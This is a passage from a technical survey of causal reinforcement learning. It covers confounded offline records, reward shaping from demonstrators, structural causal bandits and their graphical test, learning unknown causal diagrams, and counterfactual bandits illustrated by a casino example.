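The dependence on $D$ is a more serious problem. Zhang (2020), in *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, states that in some environments every online algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{DT}$. With ten such stages, $D$ exceeds a million, so an agent could need on the order of a million patients before its average loss became small.

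Records can narrow the search. The algorithm uses them to compute a range for each stage and ignores any model outside those ranges. How much this helps depends on what the doctors usually did. In the monograph's two-stage example, doctors gave one first treatment to more than 98% of patients with a certain starting condition. The chance that this treatment leads to a particular second-stage condition can therefore be narrowed to between 0.419 and 0.434. For the other treatment, the range is 0.007 to 0.992.

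The agent saves trials on any plan whose upper limit, derived from the records, is below the best plan's true value. In one simulation, the best plan was worth 0.676 and an inferior plan's upper limit was 0.628. The agent with records had much lower regret than the one without. With other coefficients, the upper limit was 0.988 and the two agents performed the same.

### Shaping rewards with a potential

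In longer tasks, an agent may take many steps before it gets a reward that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way. Poorly chosen extra rewards can change what the agent learns. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for each step towards a door might walk back and forth to keep collecting the bonus.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this with a potential function, which assigns a number $\phi_h(s)$ to each state $s$ at each step $h$. The shaped reward is

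$$y'_h=y_h+\phi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\phi_h(s_h).$$

Shaping adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential and subtracts reward when it moves to one with a lower potential, so going back and forth earns nothing extra. Over a whole episode, each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potential after the last step is 0, the shaped rewards add up to the original total minus $\phi_1(s_1)$. The agent's choices can't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

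Ideally, each state's potential would be its true optimal value, the expected reward from that state onwards under the best policy. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of 0, and every other action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. But an agent that knew these values would already have solved the task. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) instead estimates potentials from the records of demonstrators who may have seen more than the learner.

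They illustrate the danger with a walking robot that can be stable or unstable and takes either small or big steps. When it is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable. When it is unstable, it moves forward and regains its balance only if it takes the right size of step, which varies at random and is hidden from the learner. A competent demonstrator senses the right size and always chooses it, while an incompetent one always chooses the wrong size.

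| Source of the potentials | Unstable | Stable | Extra reward for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| true optimal values | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| competent demonstrator's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| incompetent demonstrator's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| upper bounds from both sets of records | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The competent demonstrator recovers from instability at no cost, so those records give the learner no reason to prefer being stable. The incompetent demonstrator's records would penalise the robot for regaining its balance. (The rules as printed don't produce all of these figures. A stable robot that takes only small steps earns the maximum reward of 1 every time, so its true value can't be lower than any demonstrator's. The rules do imply that being stable is better.)

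The last row comes from the causal Bellman equation with its worst-case terms replaced by best-case ones. Each set of records gives a valid upper bound, so Li and colleagues use the lower of the two. Although 9.0 and 9.5 are well above the true values, the difference between them is correct, and a single step's shaped reward depends only on that difference. The difference won't always be correct, because the equation guarantees only that each bound is at least as high as the true value, so the bounds can rank the states incorrectly.

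Potentials that are too high do less harm than potentials that are too low. After shaping, the most an agent can expect from a state is the state's true optimal value minus its potential. If the potential is an upper bound on that value, the difference is never positive, so an agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 is optimistic about everything it hasn't tried, which leads it to explore. If the potential is too low, the agent may start by underrating a good state and avoid it.

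This is also the main condition of their regret theorem, which covers a version of Q-UCB, an algorithm that adds optimistic bonuses to its estimates of $Q$. With rewards of at most 1 and $H$ steps per episode, every potential must lie between the state's true optimal value and $H$. Regret is then at most of order

$$\sum_{(s,x)\in G}\frac{H^5\ln(SAT)}{\Delta(s,x)}+\sum_{(s,x)\notin G}\frac{H^6\ln(SAT)}{\Delta(s,x)},$$

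where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\Delta(s,x)$ is how much worse action $x$ is than the best action in state $s$. The set $G$ contains the actions that the potentials expose as poor, which are those with

$$y-\phi_h(s)+2E[\phi_{h+1}(s')\mid s,x]+\Delta(s,x)\le V^*_h(s).$$

Here $V^*_h(s)$ is the true optimal value. For actions outside $G$, the bound is the same as the known bound for Q-UCB without shaping, so the theoretical gain is at most a factor of $H$. If the potentials are exact and no reward is negative, every inferior action is in $G$.

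Li and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds where wind can blow the agent off course. The reward is −0.1 for each step, 0.2 for a coin, and −1 for touching lava, which ends the episode. The demonstrators could sense the wind, but the learner couldn't. In the two simpler lava worlds, one demonstrator took a safe route and the other took a risky route only when the air was still. The records didn't show that the air had been still, so they made the risky route look good.

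The learner found the best policy efficiently in all three lava worlds when it used the upper bounds as potentials. Potentials based on the recorded values slowed learning by drawing the agent towards the lava. In the fourth world, which had no lava, the bounds gave no advantage over the other potentials.

The comparison with unshaped learning is less informative. Standard Q-UCB assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates of $H$, but most rewards in these worlds are negative, so the researchers expected it to do poorly. A fairer test would have included their modified algorithm, which starts its estimates at 0, without the potentials.

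### Robots with missing sensors

The method above stores a value for every state, which is impossible when states are continuous sensor readings. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (February 2026) uses neural networks instead. It works with probability densities, since any exact action has probability zero under a continuous policy. It also averages over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the best one, and searches for the best state only among nearby states. After these changes, the potentials may no longer be upper bounds. Shaping with them still can't change which policy is best, though bad potentials can slow learning.

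The researchers used six simulated tasks: four in which a robot hops, walks or runs, and two in which a robotic hand opens a door or moves a ball. They made 18 versions of these tasks by hiding different sensor readings from the learner. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. They compared shaping based on causal bounds with SAC alone, SAC with memory, and shaping with potentials obtained from the same records using CQL or T-REX. CQL estimates values conservatively, and T-REX infers a reward function from demonstrations. The scores below are each method's best average return in six versions, followed by summaries of all 18 relative to SAC alone.

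| Task and hidden reading | SAC | CQL shaping | T-REX shaping | SAC with memory | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, torso and all joint angles | 304 | 557 | 310 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah, front-tip angle | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,059 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker2D, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 2,830 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
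| Ant, an angular velocity of the torso | 3,750 | 3,190 | 3,662 | 1,225 | 2,963 |
| Door, an arm joint angle | 1,472 | 415 | 1,659 | −27 | 1,725 |
| Mean of all 18 versions | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median of all 18 versions | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Causal shaping beat SAC alone in 15 of the 18 versions and had the best score of all five methods in eight. Each method had five runs (three for SAC with memory), and many of the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. Causal shaping's mean also depends heavily on one version of Hopper, with four readings hidden, where it scored nearly four times as much as SAC alone. Without that version, the mean would be 1.14.

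Memory was the strongest competing method. It performed best in five versions, including all three of HalfCheetah, mostly by wide margins, but failed badly on Walker2D and Ant. Memory can help because a hidden joint angle or velocity persists from one moment to the next, so an agent can partly work it out from earlier readings. That persistence also breaks the independence assumption behind the causal Bellman equation. The researchers didn't test memory and causal shaping together.

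In Hopper, causal shaping tended to help more when the hidden reading was more closely related to future rewards, but no method learned to hop properly when the torso and all joint angles were hidden. Potentials from expert records gave the best results, though those from weaker demonstrators still improved on SAC alone.

### Pooling both kinds of data

Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, instead fit one model to the records and the agent's own trials together. The model contains a hidden state that affects what happens in both datasets and may also affect the demonstrator's actions, but not the agent's. Under this model, any disagreement between the records and the trials must come from what the demonstrator knew.

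In their example, a door has two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind agent should press A, which works 60% of the time. The demonstrator can see the colour, and presses A 90% of the time when it is red and 40% when it is green. In the records of the demonstrator's presses, A opens the door in 77% of tries and B in 80%, so B looks slightly better.

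The records limit A's true success rate to between 0.54 and 0.84, and B's to between 0.24 and 0.94. These upper limits wouldn't save the capped bandit any trials in the long run, because B's limit of 0.94 is far above 0.6. But suppose the agent presses each button ten times, and each button opens the door five times. Its own data leave the buttons tied at 0.5. With a large set of records, the pooled model raises A's estimate to 0.54, which puts A ahead.

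Gasse and colleagues tested this on the door and on a 50-step puzzle in which the agent must work out where a tiger is hiding. They used 512 recorded samples and varied the number of the agent's own trials. The pooled model generally learned faster than a model that ignored the records or one that treated them as the agent's own trials. It did at least as well as both when the demonstrator was perfect, random or strongly biased towards the wrong action. But both problems are tiny, and models with hidden states become much harder to fit as problems grow.

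Gasse and colleagues criticise Zhang and Bareinboim's method for treating the estimated bounds as exact. In the clinic, the standard error of treatment 1's cap is about 0.007 with 5,000 records but 0.07 with 50. If sampling error makes the best arm's cap too low, the agent may stop trying that arm. The pooled model avoids a fixed cap by weighting each dataset according to its size. But it doesn't choose the agent's next trial, and in these tests the agent acted at random. Gasse and colleagues suggest using the pooled model to guide exploration, as Zhang and Bareinboim do with their bounds.

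## Which variables should an agent act on?

Old records can spare an agent some trials, and a causal diagram can do so without any data by showing that some actions can never be the best. Reinforcement learning usually takes the list of actions as given, but in many systems an agent could choose which of several variables to set and which to leave alone. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, treat each combination of these choices as one arm of a bandit. With $n$ binary variables, the agent can set each one to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, which makes $3^n$ arms, or 243 for five variables.

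### Why acting closest to the reward can lose

In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, $Z$ affects $X$, $X$ affects the reward $Y$, and a hidden fair coin $U$ affects both $X$ and $Y$:

$$X \leftarrow Z\oplus U, \qquad Y \leftarrow X\oplus U.$$

A hypothetical ward has two drugs and two equally common types of patient. A nurse can see each patient's type $U$, but the agent can't. The nurse looks up which drug $X$ to give each type on a wall chart $Z$. Chart 1 matches each type with the drug that cures it, and chart 0 swaps the two drugs.

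| What the agent sets | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (each chart is up half the time) | $Z$ | 0.5 |
| the drug | $x\oplus U$ | 0.5 |
| the chart, to 1 | $1\oplus U\oplus U=1$ | 1 |
| the chart, to 0 | $0\oplus U\oplus U=0$ | 0 |
| both | $x\oplus U$ | 0.5 |

Putting up the right chart makes use of the nurse's knowledge of the patient's type. Choosing the drug directly gives the agent control over what cures the patient, but the agent doesn't know the patient's type and overrides a nurse who does.

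This agent's estimates are correct, as Schulte and Poupart's argument implies, and each drug does cure half of all patients. The agent still loses 0.5 per round forever because the best option isn't on its list. Adding the chart to the list would fix this, even if the agent had no diagram.

The ranking reverses if the reward is $X+U$ instead of $X\oplus U$. Setting the drug to 1 then gives an average reward of 1.5, while setting the chart to either value gives 1. Both versions have the same diagram, so an agent that knows only the diagram has to try setting the chart and try setting the drug, but it can skip the other options.

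### Which sets can the agent rule out?

Setting the chart as well as the drug is pointless, since the chart affects recovery only through the drug. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set if no smaller subset of it gives the same expected reward in every model that fits the diagram. A set meets this definition if each variable in it has a directed path to the reward that avoids the others. Hidden factors don't affect this test.

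They matter for the next one, which compares minimal sets with each other. If the agent leaves everything alone, the expected reward is an average over the charts that happen to be up:

$$E[Y]=\sum_z E[Y\mid do(z)]\,P(z)\;\le\;\max_z E[Y\mid do(z)].$$

An average can't exceed its largest term, so putting up the best chart is always at least as good as doing nothing. This argument fails for the drug because the patient's type is an unobserved confounder of drug and recovery.

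A possibly-optimal minimal intervention set is a minimal set that earns strictly more than every other minimal set in at least one model that fits the diagram. The ward has two, the chart alone and the drug alone, which cuts nine arms to four. For any chain in which $Z$ affects $X$ and $X$ affects $Y$, the answer depends on where the hidden factors are:

| Hidden factor shared by | Sets worth trying |
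|---|---|
| no pair of variables | $X$ |
| $Z$ and $Y$ | $X$, or nothing at all |
| $X$ and $Y$ | $X$ or $Z$ |
| both of these pairs | $X$, $Z$, or nothing at all |

The first row fits the common intuition that an agent should act on the direct causes of the reward. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this is right whenever the reward shares no hidden factor with anything that affects it. In the second row, the best action may be to do nothing. If $Z=1-U$, $X=Z$ and $Y=X\oplus U$, the reward is always 1 when the agent sets neither $X$ nor $Z$, and setting either one lowers the average reward to 0.5.

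### The graphical test

To test a set $W$ in any diagram, the agent can follow four steps:

1. Delete every arrow into $W$, including dashed ones, and keep only the reward and the variables that still have a path to it.
2. Start a "territory" that contains only the reward. Add any variable that shares a hidden factor with a member, and any variable that a member affects, until there is nothing left to add.
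3. Find the border, meaning the variables outside the territory with an arrow into it.
4. Keep $W$ if the border is exactly $W$, and otherwise discard it.

Setting the chart passes. Step 1 deletes nothing, and because the drug shares a hidden factor with recovery, the territory is the drug and recovery, and the border is the chart. Setting the drug also passes, because step 1 removes the dashed arrow, so the territory is recovery alone and the border is the drug. Doing nothing fails because the border is still the chart, and setting both fails because the border is only the drug.

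Hidden factors may coordinate several variables inside the territory in a way that raises the reward, and setting one of those variables can break the coordination. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the test finds every possibly-optimal set and no others. For each set that passes, they construct a model in which it is the best choice, but these models rely on exact coordination like the nurse's. The test therefore doesn't measure how often leaving variables alone increases the reward in practice.

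They also provide an algorithm that avoids testing every set. For one diagram with five settable variables, it examines four altered diagrams instead of 32. It finds three sets, which have 16 arms in total instead of 243.

### How much does a shorter list save?

Lee and Bareinboim compared four lists of arms by running standard bandit algorithms on each list in three simulations, each repeated 300 times. The table gives cumulative regret, with the number of arms in brackets. The first row is for a variant of UCB, and the others are for Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

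| Simulation | Possibly-optimal sets | Minimal sets | All combinations | Every variable at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hidden factors, 1,000 rounds | 3.0 (4) | 48.0 (49) | 72 (81) | 12 (16) |
| chain with $X$ and $Y$ confounded, 1,000 rounds | 16.1 (4) | 21.4 (5) | 42.9 (9) | 272.1 (4) |
| five settable variables, 10,000 rounds | 91.4 (16) | 472.4 (75) | 1,469.0 (243) | 2,784.8 (32) |

An agent that set every variable at once did tolerably in the simulation without hidden factors, but never found the best arm in the other two. An agent that tried all combinations would eventually find it. In the third simulation, that agent's regret was 16.07 times that of the agent with the shortest list of arms, and it had 16.13 times as many inferior arms to try. So the diagram's benefit came almost entirely from shortening the list. The agents had the correct diagram from the start.

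### Variables that can't be set, and choosing what to observe

An agent often can't set some variables, such as a patient's age. Discarding the sets that contain them can miss the best remaining option. In a chain without hidden factors, only $X$ is worth setting, but if the agent can't set $X$, then $Z$ becomes worth setting. Lee and Bareinboim (2018) extend the method to such cases in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*. They redraw the diagram with only the settable variables and the reward, keeping the influences that pass through the removed variables, and then apply the same test.

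In the same line of work, the agent can use data from one arm to estimate the expected rewards of others. An arm's expected reward can be calculated from simpler probabilities, such as how often $D$ occurs after $C$, and some of these are the same whichever arm the agent plays. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this with five variables, two of which the agent couldn't set. After 10,000 rounds, average regret was 656 with all combinations, 467 with minimal sets, 359 with possibly-optimal sets, and 281 when the agent also pooled data across the possibly-optimal sets.

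In 2020 Lee and Bareinboim extended the question to policies that also choose what to observe. These are called mixed policies. The monograph's example has two settable variables, an observable context $C$, and two hidden fair coins:

$$C\leftarrow U_1,\qquad X_1\leftarrow U_1\oplus\varepsilon,\qquad X_2\leftarrow U_2\oplus X_1\oplus C,$$
$$Y\leftarrow \big(1-(X_2\oplus U_2)\big)\vee C,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ equals 1 on 20% of rounds. The reward is 1 if $C=1$ or if $X_2$ matches $U_2$. An ordinary agent observes $C$ and sets both variables. It can't see $U_2$, so it matches it only half the time, and earns $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. Doing nothing would earn 0.9, since only the noise then spoils the match. The best policy sets $X_1$ equal to $C$, which removes the noise, and leaves $X_2$ alone. It earns 1 every time.

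Of the 15 combinations of variables to set and to observe here, the only two worth trying are those that set either $X_1$ or $X_2$ after observing $C$. In a simulation, an agent restricted to these two had an average regret of 50, compared with 1,135 for one that tried all 15 and 3,198 for the ordinary agent.

Some observations that appear to matter are useless. Suppose two decisions depend on a signal that only helps to coordinate them. The agent can do at least as well by making both decisions as if the signal always had its best value. Lee and Bareinboim's method finds many such redundancies, but a complete test for policies with observations remains an open problem.

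### Sharing information instead of removing arms

Finnian Lattimore, Tor Lattimore and Mark Reid introduced the name "causal bandits" in 2016 for a different use of the diagram. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* summarises their set-up as having $N$ factors that affect the reward independently, and $2N$ interventions. If each factor has two values, each intervention fixes one factor at one value.

Suppose there are 50 factors, each of which naturally equals 1 in half of the rounds. An agent that spread 1,000 rounds evenly over the 100 arms, one for each value of each factor, would try each arm ten times. If it watched for 1,000 rounds instead, it would see each factor at each value about 500 times. Because no hidden factor links the factors to the reward, watching a factor take a value is as informative as setting it. The agent only needs to set a factor itself to test values that rarely occur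 naturally.

Lattimore and colleagues' method can speed up learning even when the diagram rules out no arms. But it requires more knowledge than Lee and Bareinboim's test, which needs only the diagram. As Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024) note in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, Lattimore and colleagues assumed that the agent also knows how each intervention affects the reward's direct causes.

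Lattimore and colleagues judged an agent by its final choice, whereas Lee and Bareinboim counted the reward it lost while learning, known as regret. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) also aims for low regret, by sharing across arms what the agent learns about each mechanism, but its experiments still give the agent the diagram.

### Several rewards, and two corrections

A treatment may affect both survival and side effects, so there may be no single best action. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) gives an example with two rewards and three options, whose expected rewards are $(0,1)$, $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.25,0.25)$. Neither of the first two options beats the third on both rewards. But choosing between those two with a fair coin yields $(0.25,0.5)$ on average, which matches the third option on the first reward and beats it on the second.

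Their graphical test accounts for such mixtures. It also corrects the criterion in *Multi-Objective Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which could accept sets of variables that are never worth choosing. In one counterexample, the earlier criterion accepts doing nothing, even though the agent could do at least as well on the second reward by setting a variable that has no effect on the first.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, also correct graphical statements, algorithms and proofs in three of their own group's papers from 2025 and 2026. Both corrections concern extensions of the 2018 test, which remains the starting point. The errors suggest that even specialists can easily get these graphical rules wrong.

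Park and Lee also use experiments from other environments to bound an arm's reward, much as the capped bandit in the previous section used old records.

### What if nobody knows the diagram?

Lee and Bareinboim reply that the agent can easily learn the diagram, because it can intervene. To find out whether one variable affects another, it sets the first and watches the second. To detect a hidden factor, it checks whether outcomes differ between when it observes a variable taking some value and when it sets the variable to that value itself. For example, with chart 1 on the wall, every patient to whom the nurse gives drug 1 recovers, but if the agent gives everyone drug 1, only half do.

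"Easily" is too optimistic, because learning the diagram can take a very large number of rounds. Elahi and colleagues built a method from such tests and simulated it on random diagrams of 10, 15 and 20 variables. The runs took on the order of 100 million rounds, most of them used to learn the diagram. That is still far fewer than the 3.5 billion arms that 20 two-valued variables create, but a hospital could not run that many. The stated settings also allow a failure probability of 0.99, which makes the method's guarantee meaningless. A useful guarantee would take even more rounds.

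The agent doesn't need the whole diagram. Elahi and colleagues prove that some hidden factors don't change which sets of variables are worth trying. But the agent must find every hidden factor that links the reward to a variable affecting the reward. If it misses the hidden factor in the ward example, it will conclude that only the drug is worth setting and lose 0.5 per round forever.

Their method assumes that real influences never cancel out exactly. The ward example violates this assumption, although Elahi and colleagues use the same equations to explain why the diagram matters. Half of the patients recover whether the agent sets the drug to 0, sets it to 1 or leaves it alone, so a simple test would show no effect from the drug. The method would still find the best chart here, but only by luck.

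If there are no hidden factors, the agent only has to find the reward's direct causes. Even that can be hard:

- Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, greatly reduce regret for tree-shaped diagrams and some others, but prove that without certain conditions no algorithm can beat an ordinary bandit.
- Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa (2023), in *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph*, show that the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of direct causes. They avoid this by assuming that the causes' effects add up.
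- *Linear Causal Bandits* (2024) finds that in linear models, part of the price of not knowing the diagram is a fixed cost that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

Learning the direct causes may not be worthwhile. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, describe a system in which every variable is 0 unless the agent sets it. The reward is 1 only if the agent sets all $k$ direct causes to 1, but this also turns every other variable to 1. The agent can therefore learn which variables matter only from actions that earn nothing. They acknowledge that the example is extreme and that the conflict would be weaker if the variables varied naturally. Their algorithms skip learning the diagram and cut regret by up to a factor of 20 compared with existing methods.

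That shortcut depends on there being no hidden factors. Without them, setting as many variables as possible never hurts, but in the ward it does. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) allows for hidden factors. It combines records with the agent's own trials through back-door adjustment, and reports lower regret than existing methods in simulations.

Observational data usually narrow the possible causal diagrams to a family, not a single diagram. Park and Lee's algorithm looks for sets of variables that could be the best to act on in at least one member of that family. This keeps the agent from relying on a single wrong diagram, but gives it more sets to consider.

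Similarly, an expert drawing a diagram should include an arrow when in doubt, because a missing arrow can permanently exclude the best action, while an unnecessary one only adds trials. But if the diagram allows every variable to affect all later ones and every pair to share a hidden factor, the test rules out nothing and the agent must again consider all $3^n$ arms.

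## Can an agent gain by taking account of what it was about to do?

In the previous section's ward, the agent did best by leaving the choice of drug to a nurse who could see more than the agent could. The agent could also have asked which drug the nurse was about to give, then decided for itself. The same idea applies when one person plays both roles and acts on impulses whose causes they can't see.

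### A casino that profits from habits

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, the 2015 paper by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl that began the programme, describes a casino with two slot machines. Gamblers don't realise that their choice of machine is influenced by whether they are drunk and whether a light is blinking. They are drunk half the time, and the light independently blinks half the time. The casino has worked out this pattern, and its machines can sense drunkenness, so it sets the chances of winning accordingly.

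| Gambler | Light | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | off | machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober | blinking | machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| drunk | off | machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

In every row, gamblers are drawn to the worse machine. Those who play machine 1 are equally likely to come from the first row or the last, so they win $(0.10+0.20)/2=0.15$ of the time. The two middle rows give the same figure for machine 2.

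The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors run a randomised trial, sending gamblers to machines regardless of which one they would have chosen. In the trial, machine 1 pays out $(0.10+0.50+0.40+0.20)/4=0.30$ of the time, and so does machine 2. The casino passes, although customers who choose their own machines win half as often as the trial suggests.

A gambler who notices which machine they were about to play, and plays the other, wins $(0.50+0.40)/2=0.45$ of the time.

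An ordinary bandit algorithm never finds this strategy. It estimates each machine's average payout under its own choices, correctly gets 0.30 for both, and does no better than choosing between them at random, however long it plays.

The strategy works because the inclination carries information about the hidden causes. Someone about to play machine 1 is either sober with the light off or drunk with it blinking, and machine 2 is better in both cases. The gambler doesn't need to know which case applies, or even that drink and lights matter. With these payouts, knowing both would not raise the win rate, since choosing the better machine for each combination of drink and light also wins 0.45 of the time on average. If the casino swapped the two machines' payouts for drunk gamblers only, going against the inclination would win 0.35 of the time, while a gambler who knew both causes would still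 win 0.45.

### A counterfactual that an experiment can measure

The gambler is looking for the machine $x$ that maximises

$$E[Y_x\mid X=x'],$$

which is the expected reward had I played $x$, given that I was about to play $x'$. (A related quantity, the average gain from a treatment among people who would naturally take it, is known in statistics as the effect of treatment on the treated.) When $x$ and $x'$ are the same machine, the casino's ordinary records contain the answer, 0.15. When they differ, the expression combines what the gambler would naturally have done with the result of doing something else, which puts it on Pearl's top level.

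An experiment can measure such quantities if it records people's choices before they act on them. An experimenter can stop the gambler just before they play, write down the machine they intend to use, and then flip a coin to decide which one they play. Researchers long thought that experiments could not measure these quantities. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), which Shpitser and Pearl first presented in 2007, points out that no experiment can have the same person "both given and not given treatment". That would rule out the measurement only if experimenters had to let people carry out their natural choice in order to learn it.

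Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, define the intention $I$ as the output of the equation $f_X$ before anyone acts on it. They prove that randomising within each intention gives the right answer for any number of actions:

$$E[Y_x\mid X=x']=E[Y\mid I=x',do(x)].$$

The method works only if the recorded intention is what the gambler would really have done and the interruption doesn't affect the odds. The habit behind the intention also has to stay the same. If gamblers who had learned the method began to feel drawn to the other machine, their old results would no longer apply.

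With two actions, nobody has to record an intention at all. Half of the gamblers in the inspectors' trial were inclined to play machine 1, so that machine's trial average is

$$0.30=0.5\times0.15+0.5\times E[Y_1\mid X=2],$$

which makes the unknown term 0.45. A gambler with the casino's records and the inspectors' report could work out the winning strategy before placing a bet. With four machines there are twelve unknown terms and only four such equations, so the agent has to experiment.

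### What the simulations found

The 2015 algorithm, Causal Thompson Sampling, keeps a separate estimate for each combination of intended and executed action. It uses the records to fill in the combinations where the two agree, so it only has to learn what happens when it acts against its intention. It also gives extra weight to whichever action looks better so far. Bareinboim and colleagues compared it with two other versions of Thompson sampling, one that ignored the intention and one that used the intention but not the records. The table shows cumulative regret after 1,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs.

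| Simulation | Ignores intention | Uses intention | Uses intention and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| the casino | 150.47 | 11.03 | 0.94 |
| records and trial disagree | 83.56 | 13.39 | 4.71 |

The top left figure matches the payouts, which imply a loss of 0.15 per round for 1,000 rounds. In the other simulation, machine 1 has the higher win rate in the records (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 has a slightly higher one in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). Neither machine is the best choice for everyone. Going against the inclination again wins 0.45 of the time.

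The 2017 paper extends the casino example to four machines. Gamblers win 20% of the time on the casino floor and 40% in a randomised trial. According to the payout table, they could win 60% of the time by always playing the machine after the one they intended to play.

Forney and colleagues add the trial results to the agent's data. Suppose that machine 0 wins 40% of the time in the trial, and that the agent already knows its rate for three of the four equally common intentions: 20%, 30% and 50%. The rate for the remaining intention must then be $4\times40-20-30-50=60\%$. The algorithm combines such calculations with the agent's own results, giving more weight to the less variable estimates. (It also compares different machines under the same intention. In the algebra, that comparison only re-estimates how common the intention is, which the agent could simply count.)

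Over 3,000 rounds, adding the trial data cut regret from 65.04 to 42.23 in the four-machine casino. It cut regret from 64.70 to 36.91 in a version where one machine had the highest average payout but was the right choice for only one intention. In all these simulations, the researchers chose the payouts and the agent observed its intention without error.

### Is this just a contextual bandit?

In a contextual bandit, the agent observes some information, called the context, before each choice and learns which arm is best in each context. The agent's intention could be part of that context. Reviewers raised this point in 2015, and their comments are on the NeurIPS (then NIPS) page for *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. One wrote that if the agent can observe its intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. Another noted that the casino example has an even simpler solution. If the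 arms are relabeled "follow my intuition" and "go against it", an ordinary bandit algorithm will quickly learn to pull the second. The first arm then pays 0.15 and the second 0.45.

The researchers concede in their reply that contextual bandit algorithms can solve the problem if intent is used as the context, and they call this the essence of the proposal.

Their results also support the reviewers. The contextual bandit, shown in the middle column of the table above, accounts for 93% of the total reduction in regret in the casino simulation and 89% in the other. The remaining reduction doesn't show that causal reasoning beats a contextual bandit on equal terms, because only the causal algorithm could use the records.

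Schulte and Poupart's argument also covers this case, because an intention the agent has noted is another observed cause of its action.

The 2015 paper anticipates the objection in a footnote, which cautions that not every variable is a legitimate context. Adjusting for the wrong variable can bias estimates from old records, but this is much less of a concern in an agent's own trials. If the agent has recorded everything its policy uses, it can safely include anything it observed before acting. Including an irrelevant context does slow learning, because with four machines the agent has to estimate sixteen averages instead of four.

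So the causal account gives the designer a reason to record the agent's intended action before overriding it, but not a better learning algorithm. The usual bandit model gives no reason to record the intention.

It also explains how to use data that other people collected. Records of people following their own inclinations show what happens when the intended and executed actions agree, provided that the agent's intentions arise in the same way as theirs. Trial results constrain what happens when the two actions differ. If there are only two actions to choose from, comparing the records with the trial also shows whether the intention is worth recording. If each action has the same average reward in both, its expected reward doesn't depend on the intention, so recording the intention can't help.

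Even when records and a trial disagree, an agent may gain nothing by considering what it was about to do. In the clinic from earlier sections, where they disagree sharply, treatment 1 cures a quarter of the patients to whom doctors were about to give it, and treatment 0 would cure half of them. Neither treatment helps the other patients. Knowing the doctor's intention therefore changes the forecast for a patient, but the decision is still to give everyone treatment 0, which cures 40%.

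In the monograph, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the agent's intention is never worse than the best policy that doesn't, because an agent can always ignore its intention. If there is no unmeasured confounder, the two policies do equally well.

### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which other counterfactuals can be measured. They generalise the casino procedure into what they call counterfactual randomisation, in which the experimenter sets the value of $X$ that one or more later processes receive, without erasing the value $X$ naturally took.

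This is sometimes possible even when nobody can change $X$ itself. In one example, auditors want to know whether an automated speeding-ticket system penalises cars for their colour. They can edit the video so that the program receives footage of a red car, although the real car was blue and other drivers reacted to it as a blue car.

The main restriction is that each person or case can go through each process only once. From this, Raghavan and Bareinboim derive an algorithm that takes a causal diagram and a list of available interventions and determines whether an experiment could draw samples from a given counterfactual distribution. If the experimenter can set the input to every process separately, sampling is possible unless a variable needed to produce the outcomes of interest would have to occur under two different conditions.

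| Question | Can an experiment sample it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What I intended, and the reward of another action | yes | the intention and the reward each occur once |
| One person's rewards under two different actions | no | the reward would have to occur twice |
| What I intended, the reward I got, and the reward of another action | no | the reward would have to occur twice |
| The effect of $x$ on one outcome and of $x'$ on a different one | sometimes | it depends on whether the two effects share an intermediate step |

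The third row rules out direct experiments on what would have happened after a reward has already arrived.

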